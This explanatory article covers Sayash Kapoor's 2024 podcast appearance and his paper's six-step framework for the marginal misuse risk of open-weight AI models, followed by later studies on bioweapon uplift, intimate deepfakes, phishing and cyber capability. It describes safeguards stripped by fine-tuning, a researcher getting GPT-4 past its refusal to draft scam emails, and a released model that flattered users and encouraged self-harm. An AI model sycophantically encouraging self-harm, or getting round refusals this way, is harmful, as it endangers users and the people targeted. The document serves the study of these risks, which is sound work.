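# Sayash Kapoor on the TWIML AI Podcast: assessing the risks of open foundation models (2024)

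## What was the episode about, and why were open models disputed?

*Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* (2024) is episode 675 of the TWIML AI Podcast, Sam Charrington's interview programme on machine learning. It came out on 11 March 2024 and runs for a little over 40 minutes. The guest, Sayash Kapoor, was then a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton University, working at its Center for Information Technology Policy. He and Charrington discussed how much risk a company adds when it lets anyone download a powerful AI model instead of only offering access to it through the company's own servers.

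According to TWIML AI's show notes (2024), Kapoor discusses a paper he had just co-written, the controversy over AI safety, the risks and benefits of releasing models, and how people who disagree might find common ground for assessing threats. The notes specifically mention the fear that open language models could help someone make a biological weapon, and the use of open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII).

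The reading list attached to the notes includes sources from several sides of the argument. It has papers by researchers who feared that language models would widen access to pandemic viruses, and an article, "Can Chatbots Help You Build a Bioweapon?", which Kapoor's paper cites for the view that information may not be the main obstacle to building one. It also links to StopNCII.org, a service that coordinates the removal of intimate images across platforms; Civitai, a site where people share customised image models; and OSS-Fuzz, a tool for finding bugs in software. The policy documents are an open letter in favour of openness, another asking for legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems, and a legislative framework from two US senators who had criticised Meta's handling of its models. The list ends with earlier episodes featuring Dawn Song and Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the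 paper with Kapoor.

### The paper and its authors

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out what distinguishes open models, what good they do, and how to judge the risk they add. It is dated 27 February 2024, just under two weeks before the episode. Kapoor and Stanford's Rishi Bommasani led the work jointly. Stanford CRFM's project page of the same name (2024) lists 25 authors from 16 organisations and the paper's acceptance as an oral presentation at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Kapoor and colleagues published the final version in the conference's proceedings that July as a "position paper", a category for arguments about the field. Its abstract used Llama 3 instead of Llama 2 as the example of an open language model.

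Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations with a stake in the dispute over open models. Joelle Pineau was at Meta, which releases the Llama models. Yacine Jernite was at Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading open models, and Peter Cihon was at GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. Others came from EleutherAI, which trains open models, and from Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. None listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the remaining authors were at universities, and the funding came from philanthropic programmes and a Stanford institute. The authors' affiliations are a reason to read the paper's account of the benefits with some care, though they state a limit to nearly every benefit they claim.

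### What counts as open

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as an image generator or the language model behind a chatbot, that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. They determine what the model does, so anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Kapoor and colleagues call a foundation model open if its weights are widely available, and closed otherwise. People who use a closed model send requests to a service run by the developer or a partner and get answers back without having the weights.

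This definition is permissive. The developer need not publish the training data or the code, and may attach a licence that forbids some uses or some users, such as children. "Open source" has a stricter meaning, which the Open Source Initiative was still working out for AI. Kapoor and his co-authors concede that splitting all models into open and closed is reductive. They draw the line at the weights because many of the alleged risks begin when the developer gives up exclusive control. After that, a fraudster can ignore a licence that prohibits fraud.

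Much of what people do with model weights is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a harmless example, in which the company fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Amazon reviews so that it could generate new ones for a chosen star rating and product category. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and shown that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each.

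### The dispute before the episode

The dispute over release also began with GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full model in February 2019, fearing misleading news, impersonation and spam, then published larger and larger versions over the year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that outside researchers meanwhile reproduced the model in whole or in part. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August 2022 the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a filter for unwanted images and a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* noted that users could readily adjust the filter. This time, however, users easily got round the filter, and pornography made with offshoots of the model spread across the internet, some of it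 resembling real people. In early 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within days somebody had put the whole model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported that Meta would continue its open research regardless. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what the company had done to assess the risk.

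The U.S. Senate letter (2023) is a useful statement of the case against open models, partly because the senators accepted that these models let a wider community find and fix flaws, and that keeping AI inside a few companies could stifle competition. They objected to the loss of control. The owner of a central service can update it when abuse appears, but criminals can keep a downloaded model for good. The senators pointed to the sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, and they faulted Meta for publishing almost nothing about the dangers it had considered. They also acknowledged that people had misused ChatGPT, a closed product, for malware and fraud, which complicates the comparison between open and closed models.

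Governments were already writing rules for AI when Charrington and Kapoor spoke. A US executive order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to report on open models, and a public consultation for that report was under way. The European Union's newly negotiated AI Act exempted open models from some of its duties. Both sides of the dispute could agree that developers lose control of a model once they release it openly. They disagreed about how much harm this causes that would not have happened anyway. The paper provides a six-step framework for assessing that additional harm for one kind of misuse at a time.

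### Five properties, each with two sides

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models before they discuss risk, starting with broader access. Anyone can obtain the weights, and the LLaMA release suggests that this holds even when the developer tries to choose the recipients. Some people still can't use the models because they lack the skill or can't cover the cost of computing. Broader access benefits everyone else equally, including university laboratories without a partnership deal and scammers without an account that somebody could suspend.

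The second property is greater customisability. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or remove parts of it. Developers in Thailand used this freedom to build a Thai language model. Users can also train away the refusals that a developer has built in. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Closed models can also be customised, though less. OpenAI was already letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its own service in January 2024, and the paper cites research showing that this can weaken safeguards too.

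Local use shows most clearly how the same feature of open models can both help and harm. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and fine-tune it on patient records without sending those records to an outside company. Banks have similar reasons to run models locally. But a person who makes abusive images can also work on a private machine, where no company sees the request and the user can turn off any filter. Casper says this is why people who generate sexual images of children prefer open models. It is hard to see how a developer could allow the first use and prevent the second, since both depend on data staying on the user's own computers.

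Developers also cannot withdraw an open model once they release it. They and the hosting site can stop new downloads, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month by the time of the paper. Scientists benefit from this permanence, because developers regularly retire closed models and nobody can then repeat experiments on them.

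The last property is weak monitoring. People run open models on their own hardware, on rented cloud machines, or through companies that specialise in hosting models, and by default the developer observes none of this use. Some monitoring is still possible, because the specialist hosts know which models they are running and could work with developers to catch some abuse. A closed service does not guarantee control either. Kapoor and colleagues write that its developer can restrict or block malicious users "in theory". Casper and colleagues add that when use is scattered over private machines, researchers struggle to find out how far a model has spread and what people do with it. This makes both the harms and the benefits hard to measure.

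### The benefits and their limits

Kapoor and colleagues derive five benefits from these properties. The first concerns who decides what a model may say or do. The developer of a closed model decides this alone for everyone, which gives it a power that Kapoor and colleagues compare to that of social media platforms. The developer of an open model sets only the initial limits, which others can change. This does disperse power, but the same ability to retrain a model also lets people remove its safeguards, so whether it is a benefit in a given case depends on who retrains the model.

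The argument that open models help innovation is that firms can adapt them to private data and neglected languages. But the developers of open models seldom receive the logs and feedback that closed services collect from their users and use to improve the next version. Customisation also splits usage into many small variants, which works against economies of scale. The authors therefore thought in 2024 that open models might improve more slowly. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

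The argument for open models seems strongest in science. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, and so do many who work on security. One team used open models to devise attacks that also worked on closed ones. Another wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic remarks, and needed a model without the filters that most closed services impose. But weights alone do not reveal the training data, which researchers need to answer some questions. To learn whether a model amplifies a bias or merely repeats it, they have to compare the model with the data. They also need the data to check whether a high test score means anything, since the test questions may have been in the training set.

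Open models also leave gaps in transparency. Outsiders can probe them for faults, but the weights don't reveal where the data came from, how much energy the training took, or how the model's use affected people. Kapoor and colleagues cited a 2023 index in which major open developers tended to disclose more than closed ones. A later edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor and Bommasani co-wrote, weakens that evidence. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average was about 41. Open developers still did better than closed ones overall, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, raised the open group's average with a mean score of 81. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average for all companies, and their models matter most in practice.

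The remaining benefit is economic. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw can reach all of them, as happened in 2018 when the Meltdown and Spectre attacks exposed weaknesses common to most computer processors. Varied, customised models should reduce that danger. They should also help smaller firms compete, because a company that builds on Llama 2 avoids a training bill that Kapoor and colleagues estimate at around $6 million (3.3 million hours of chip time at $1.80 an hour). Open models are unlikely to change concentration further up the supply chain, because everyone who trains or runs a model still needs chips and data centres, and few companies supply those.

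The authors admit that these economic gains are largely unmeasured and may not appear at all if firms choose models for quality rather than openness. Some later usage data is consistent with that concern. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, found that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen handled large volumes of cheap work while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the expensive tasks. Models that cost 10% less had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the whole market, and a comparison across models cannot show how a price cut would affect any one of them. Still, open models seem so far to have brought more competition to routine work than to the part of the market where the leading closed developers charge most.

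## How does the paper measure the risk an open model adds?

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of an open model as the harm people do with it that would not have happened otherwise. A language model that can write fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals can get equally good ones from closed chatbots. It may add a lot if it lets one person do what used to take a team. The paper counts only deliberate misuse, and calls each specific way of doing harm, such as scam calls with a cloned voice, a misuse vector.

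The method comes from threat modelling, a computer security practice in which engineers write down who might attack a system, how, and what defences already exist before deciding what to protect. Kapoor and his co-authors turned this into six steps for open models. In their plain-language summary for Stanford, they explain that they wanted to follow harm along its whole path, not only the part that involves AI. A scam email, for example, has to be written, delivered, opened and believed, and a defender can step in at any of those points.

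### The six steps

The analyst first identifies the threat by specifying the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is, and what resources they have. Researchers who write about "cybersecurity risk" often lump together finding flaws in software and writing malware, which need separate analyses. The risk a model adds also depends on who uses it. A state intelligence service probably has good tools already, so a free model may change little for it but could help a lone fraudster a good deal. An analysis that doesn't specify the actor can end up assuming attackers who are as skilled as a state service and as numerous as fraudsters.

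The next step is to estimate the existing risk, which is the harm that happens without open models. Phishing, propaganda and attacks on infrastructure are all older than these models. An analyst who doesn't subtract this risk will see every crime that involves an open model as one the model caused.

The third step is to list the existing defences and assess how well they work. These include technical defences, such as spam filters and malware download warnings, and legal ones, such as laws against distributing images of child abuse. Without this step, it is easy to mistake making harmful material for doing harm. For example, language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but a propagandist also has to run fake accounts and hide them from the platforms' moderators. Kapoor and colleagues think this probably costs more than the writing.

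The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. The model may only duplicate what people can already get, as when it repeats biology from Wikipedia, or it may create a problem that existing defences can handle. The paper gives scam emails as an example of the second case, on the grounds that filters can catch them whether a person or a machine wrote them. But a model can also make something new possible, such as sexual images of a particular person from a fine-tuned image generator, or produce so much harmful material that the police can't keep up. Without this step, the analyst has shown only that the model can do something bad, not that it makes things worse.

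The measured risk depends on the baseline with which the analyst compares the open model. The baseline can be the status quo or a closed version of the same model. The closed version is the more useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to release the weights or sell access through a service. The analyst then has to check how well the closed model's safeguards work, since users can often get around a model's refusals with prompts or remove them by fine-tuning. Assuming that the closed model would never help a criminal would exaggerate the risk of openness.

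Defences also change, so the fifth step is to judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. AI may help, for instance by detecting disinformation or finding bugs before attackers do. An analyst who skips this step can overstate the risk if an easy fix is coming, or understate it if people are counting on a fix that nobody knows how to build.

In the last step, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become to run, and how quickly criminals will adapt. Two researchers can agree on all the present facts and still disagree about the risk because only one of them expects filters to keep up. If neither writes that assumption down, they will appear to be arguing about the model.

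### An invented example

Kapoor and colleagues don't put numbers on these steps, so the numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. The number of victims is the number of emails sent, times the share that gets past the filters, times the share of delivered emails that succeed.

Suppose criminals send 100,000 scam emails. Filters stop 99% of them, and 2% of the 1,000 that arrive succeed, so there are 20 victims. An open model then lets the criminals send twice as many emails and write them better, so 2,000 arrive and 3% of those succeed, which makes 60 victims. The absolute risk is 60 victims, and the marginal risk is the 40 that the model adds.

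Email providers might respond with filters that stop 99.5% of the emails. Only 1,000 would then arrive, the total would fall to 30 victims, and the marginal risk would fall to 10. Improving the filters by half a percentage point would remove three quarters of the added harm, so an assessment that ignores the response could be badly wrong. But the figure of 10 assumes that the providers improved their filters because of the open model. If they would have done so anyway, there would have been 10 victims without the model instead of 20, and the model would be adding 20.

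Suppose the old filters are back in place and a closed model would already have produced 50 victims. The open model adds 10 to that, or 40 compared with a world that has neither model. Both figures are correct, and two people who each quote one could argue without noticing that they are answering different questions.

### The review of seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to score earlier research. They found seven misuse vectors that people had linked to open models and chose one study for each. A study qualified if it analysed the vector and discussed openness, even if it did not compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. The researchers then judged whether each study had addressed each step fully, partly or not at all, and gave their reasons in an appendix. The table shows their scores.

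| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored scam emails | Full | Part | None | None | Part | None |
| Cyberattacks (malware) | Part | None | Part | None | Part | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Part | None | None | Part | Full |
| Bioweapons | Full | None | Part | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part | Full |
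| NCII | Full | Part | None | Part | Part | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all of them named a clear threat, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk and two offered only some. One of those two, a report on non-consensual intimate images, showed that open models were driving the growth of services that make such images, but did not compare them with closed models or with Photoshop. The bioweapons study, which had the lowest score, recommended against letting model weights spread without checking what a person could already find online. Two later studies that did check found no significant advantage for people who used a language model.

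One study per vector is a small sample. The appendix doesn't describe a search procedure or a second scorer, and the voice-cloning study dates from 2019, before most of the models in dispute existed. Some of the studies also had other aims, so it is not surprising that they left steps out. The review shows that research cited in this debate often lacked the most important comparison, but it can't show that nobody had made that comparison elsewhere.

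### Scam emails and child abuse images

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, studied scam emails tailored to their recipients. Hazell used GPT-4 to write a program that collected the Wikipedia page of every British MP elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 to turn the pages into short biographies. Since GPT-4 was trained to refuse a direct request for a scam email, Hazell asked it what makes such emails effective and put the answers into the prompt along with the biographies. This produced emails for more than 600 MPs at a fraction of a cent each, but Hazell never sent them.

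Kapoor and colleagues gave the study full marks for identifying the threat, which was low-skilled criminals using a model to write phishing emails. The study partly addressed the damage phishing already does and possible new defences, but it did not examine how many of the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. In terms of the invented example, Hazell showed that the number of emails could rise cheaply, but did not measure how many would be delivered or succeed.

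The study also contains little about open models. Hazell tried only one, a version of Meta's LLaMA, and after a quick look judged its email about as good as GPT-3.5's, though its output was less consistent. If anything, the results suggest that closed models could already do the job and that their safeguards were easy to bypass, which would make the risk added by openness smaller. Hazell did not claim otherwise. The paper acknowledges that there was little evidence of open language models causing significant harm through large-scale cybercrime, and cautions policymakers against rushing to regulate them. It also warns that powerful open models could undermine any policy that depends on controlling access.

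The one complete analysis was *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation. The report identified the people involved as hobbyist groups and members of forums that share child sexual abuse material (CSAM). As a baseline, it reported that less than 1% of the material on those forums was both computer-generated and photorealistic. The defences it described were the law and the lists of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images. A newly generated image would not be on such a list.

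Thiel and colleagues then connected the added harm to open models specifically. Most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models, and people who have the weights can disable the watermark meant to identify an image as AI-made. The report described several harms:

- Offenders can make new images of children who have already suffered abuse.
- People caught with real images can claim that a computer made them.
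- Moderators and police have to search through more and more lifelike fakes to find children who are in danger.

It also reviewed possible defences, such as taking known abuse images out of training data and making watermarks harder to remove, and explained where each falls short. Finally, it set out what was uncertain, including whether the law covered generated images.

An analysis can get a full score on the six steps with a well-supported argument and a few figures, without measuring a large harm or estimating the number of extra victims. Here the share was less than 1%, and much of the case rested on what was likely to come next. The Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement of the findings, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, warned that the problem was growing and would probably get worse unless many organisations acted. Consistent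 with that forecast, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) later called the arrival of open image models a "significant step-change", because people without technical skills could now misuse them.

### Missing evidence

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. It isn't enough on its own to show that open models add risk, but it isn't evidence that they add little either. Where the table has "None" under marginal risk, the study had not made the comparison, which is different from making it and finding no effect. Kapoor and colleagues recognise part of this, and warn in their Stanford summary that a minimal marginal risk today does not rule out a larger one later. One of them drew a more reassuring lesson in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, hoping for a debate grounded in "today's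 reality" and not in hypothetical future scenarios. That seems to overlook the possibility that a risk nobody has measured is already here.

Scam emails are a good test because researchers have since filled in part of what Hazell's study lacked. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Open models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised web search results about a person and wrote a tailored email. About 10% of recipients clicked on the link, compared with about 4% for generic emails. Each tailored email cost around three cents. A phishing expert who wrote 100 emails by hand from the same kind of information achieved a click rate of 24.2%, but needed nearly 12 hours.

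The results on filters are more worrying. The researchers had the university's spam filter let their emails through for the experiment, but they report that the university's commercial filtering systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when exposed to them. That is far below the 99% in the invented example, and it counts against the assumption that existing filters will catch scam emails whoever writes them. Czybik and colleagues put more trust in measures that limit the damage after someone clicks, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting what any one account can access. BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, likewise recommends planning for attackers to eventually get into some accounts.

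The experiment does not establish the marginal risk of open models. It measured clicks, not stolen passwords or money. The overall averages also probably overstate the effect of tailoring somewhat, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online. Among people who did have some, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the group. On the other hand, the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, which may have lowered all the rates.

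There was no large-scale comparison with a closed model either. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the local models, and the researchers had used GPT-4o, another closed model, to create examples for fine-tuning the open model that wrote the emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found that fully automated emails could match those of human experts. In their experiment with 101 people, the click rate was 54% for both kinds of email and 12% for a control group. These results make it hard to argue that language models add nothing to email fraud, but they don't show how much of the increase depends on the weights being open, or how much criminals could get from a closed service that failed to detect them.

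Even so, the missing evidence turned out to matter, and it came after anyone could download the models. The emails came from versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Phi small enough to run on a single graphics card. Developers can't withdraw an open model, so there is a strong reason to measure marginal risk before release, when the results can still affect whether they release it.

### What the method leaves out

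Kapoor and colleagues say that their six steps are not a complete procedure for deciding whether to release a model. The steps include no way to weigh added risks against added benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a useful model closed. An analyst could find that a model adds 40 victims of fraud and still not know whether releasing it would be a mistake. The analyst also studies one misuse vector at a time, but a developer can't release the weights for some uses and withhold them for others, so somebody has to add up the results across all the vectors.

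The method also can't cover risks that nobody has thought of, since its first step is to name a threat. Repeating the assessment as models improve would help with the next release, but not with copies already in circulation.

An assessment can identify the right defence and who needs to put it in place, but it gives them no incentive to do so. To reduce non-consensual intimate imagery, for instance, the developers of open image models would have to work with social media companies and model-sharing sites such as Civitai.

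Kapoor and colleagues do not consider AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. They mention it only in a footnote to the paper, where they call such scenarios speculative. They leave it out because they focus on deliberate misuse. Their first step is to identify a malicious actor and that actor's resources, and in a takeover the actor would be the model itself. Someone who thinks takeover is the main danger of releasing powerful models could therefore accept all six steps and every score in the table and still be just as worried.

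## What does the evidence show on bioweapons, sexual imagery and software attacks?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought the research on bioweapons was too limited to show that open models added risk. They judged that open models already added considerable risk of sexual images of real people, but little risk from automated tools for finding software flaws. Later evidence has cast more doubt on their conclusions about bioweapons and software than on their conclusion about sexual images.

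### Bioweapons

The episode's reading list includes the bioweapons study that scored badly in the paper's review, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (2023), which asks whether open release would put pandemic viruses within many people's reach. Gopal and colleagues ran a hackathon in which participants asked two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, openly malicious questions about how to obtain a dangerous virus. The standard version usually refused, but a version tuned to comply gave some participants nearly all the key information.

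Kapoor and colleagues objected that nobody in the study had used only the internet, so the result did not show what the model added. Gopal and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that closed models' safeguards would hold, and did not discuss existing controls on buying materials and equipment.

Two groups published the missing comparison in early 2024. Mouton and colleagues at the research institute RAND had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave research questions to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. These results supported the paper's doubts at the time. However, studies of this size can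 miss a moderate effect, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

By August 2025, OpenAI was using a method close to the paper's to decide whether to release a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make gpt-oss, its new open model, as dangerous as they could before releasing it. They assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

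The researchers compared these versions with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what a criminal might get by tricking it. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered gpt-oss matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In simulated network attacks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

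Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But an attacker might achieve more than they did, since their training data was limited and their tools were basic. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in real misuse, and OpenAI was judging its own product. The conclusion also depended on what other developers had already released, and the researchers warned that absolute risk matters as well as added risk.

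OpenAI had also cut some of the biology in the model's training data by about half, which didn't substantially affect the scores. Casper and colleagues report that other teams have had more success with filtering, which would be a valuable defence for open models because it doesn't depend on the developer controlling access.

But test scores don't measure what a person can do with a model. Two groups studied this using models from mid-2025 and got very different results.

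Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of written and computer tasks. People with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without models had scores on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so this comparison may make the novices look better than they were. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

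The other experiment took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 novices to work for eight weeks, without a teacher, on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. About half could use leading closed models, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, as well as the internet. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

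So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The group with models did get further, with more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

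One explanation is that laboratory work requires a practical feel that nobody can get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several things and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 started the hands-on stage with a choice that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

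Bad advice from the models may therefore explain part of the poor result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they think, reasonably, that a new trial could find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier to misuse. Their organisation, SecureBio, also contributed to the written-task study and the reanalysis, so much of the evidence for concern comes from one group.

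Finding and applying the right facts is evidently hard even when they are public. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the control group had the internet and plenty of time but still did far worse than people with a model. So although "the information is already online" was a good objection to the 2023 hackathon, it no longer settles whether models add to the risk. In the laboratory, the effect in 2025 was between nothing and a modest benefit, and it may be larger with current models.

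It is less clear how much of this risk comes from openness, because both experiments relied mainly on closed models. In the written-task study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so an open model might have added little at that point. But developers of closed models can act on the misuse they see. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support bioweapons development. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive ones. Openness therefore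 probably adds more risk than it did in 2024, but neither experiment measured the added risk.

### Sexual images of real people

People were making sexual fakes long before open image models existed. Kapoor and colleagues mention Photoshop and a Telegram bot that used simpler software to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They still judged the added risk considerable, because open models made it much easier to produce such images of a particular person.

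Someone with technical skill can fine-tune an image model to depict a particular woman. Once that person shares the model, people without that skill can use it, including many who could not have made a convincing fake in Photoshop. Many of these models also run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so an abuser needs no special equipment.

Kapoor and colleagues supported this judgement with reports of real incidents, but did not estimate how many of the images people would have made anyway with older tools. By their own standard, this is incomplete evidence of marginal risk, but it is much stronger than the evidence on bioweapons because there were already victims and it was clear how the models had contributed.

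They saw no realistic way to stop image models from spreading because the models were already on so many ordinary devices. They recommended acting on distribution instead, including that of specially tuned models through sites such as Civitai. A site loses little by removing a model tuned to make sexual images of one real woman because, unlike a general image generator, it has hardly any legitimate uses.

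The images also have to reach an audience. StopNCII lets a person create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to find and remove copies. This can work for photographs, Photoshop fakes and AI-generated images. But it misses images the victim doesn't know about. It also misses new fakes, as do the lists of known child abuse images. People can also share images in encrypted groups or on small anonymous sites, which is why Kapoor and colleagues were unsure how well new laws would work.

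Civitai and the US Congress have since acted along these lines. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that depict real people. That month the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. Both measures make abuse harder to spread, but neither removes the tuned models that people have already downloaded. Fewer such models on Civitai would not in itself show that people were making fewer images, because they could use old copies or another site.

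Modified open image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. Closed services can fail badly too. Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to digitally undress women in photographs. X could restrict the feature after the outcry, but a closed model is safer than an open one only if the company enforces its rules.

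### Finding and exploiting software flaws

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let them into a program. Hackers already had automated tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks it. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities. They also showed that both ChatGPT and Llama 2 could spot the same flaw in a piece of code. A closed service would have trouble stopping such use, because people who ask for code to be checked for flaws usually want to fix them.

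They also expected AI to help defenders. Google was already using language models to improve OSS-Fuzz, its bug-finding tool, and a company can search its own systems more easily than an outsider can. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. They therefore based the low rating on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and not lose ground dramatically as models improved.

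In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

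Models are improving substantially within a few months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader would manage tasks roughly a third to a half as long. This comparison is rough, and two closed models released in April exceeded the trend.

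Estimates of the gap also vary with the model and the test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the US government's AI testing centre, put Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same network attack, against 28.5 for the best closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases that estimate on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

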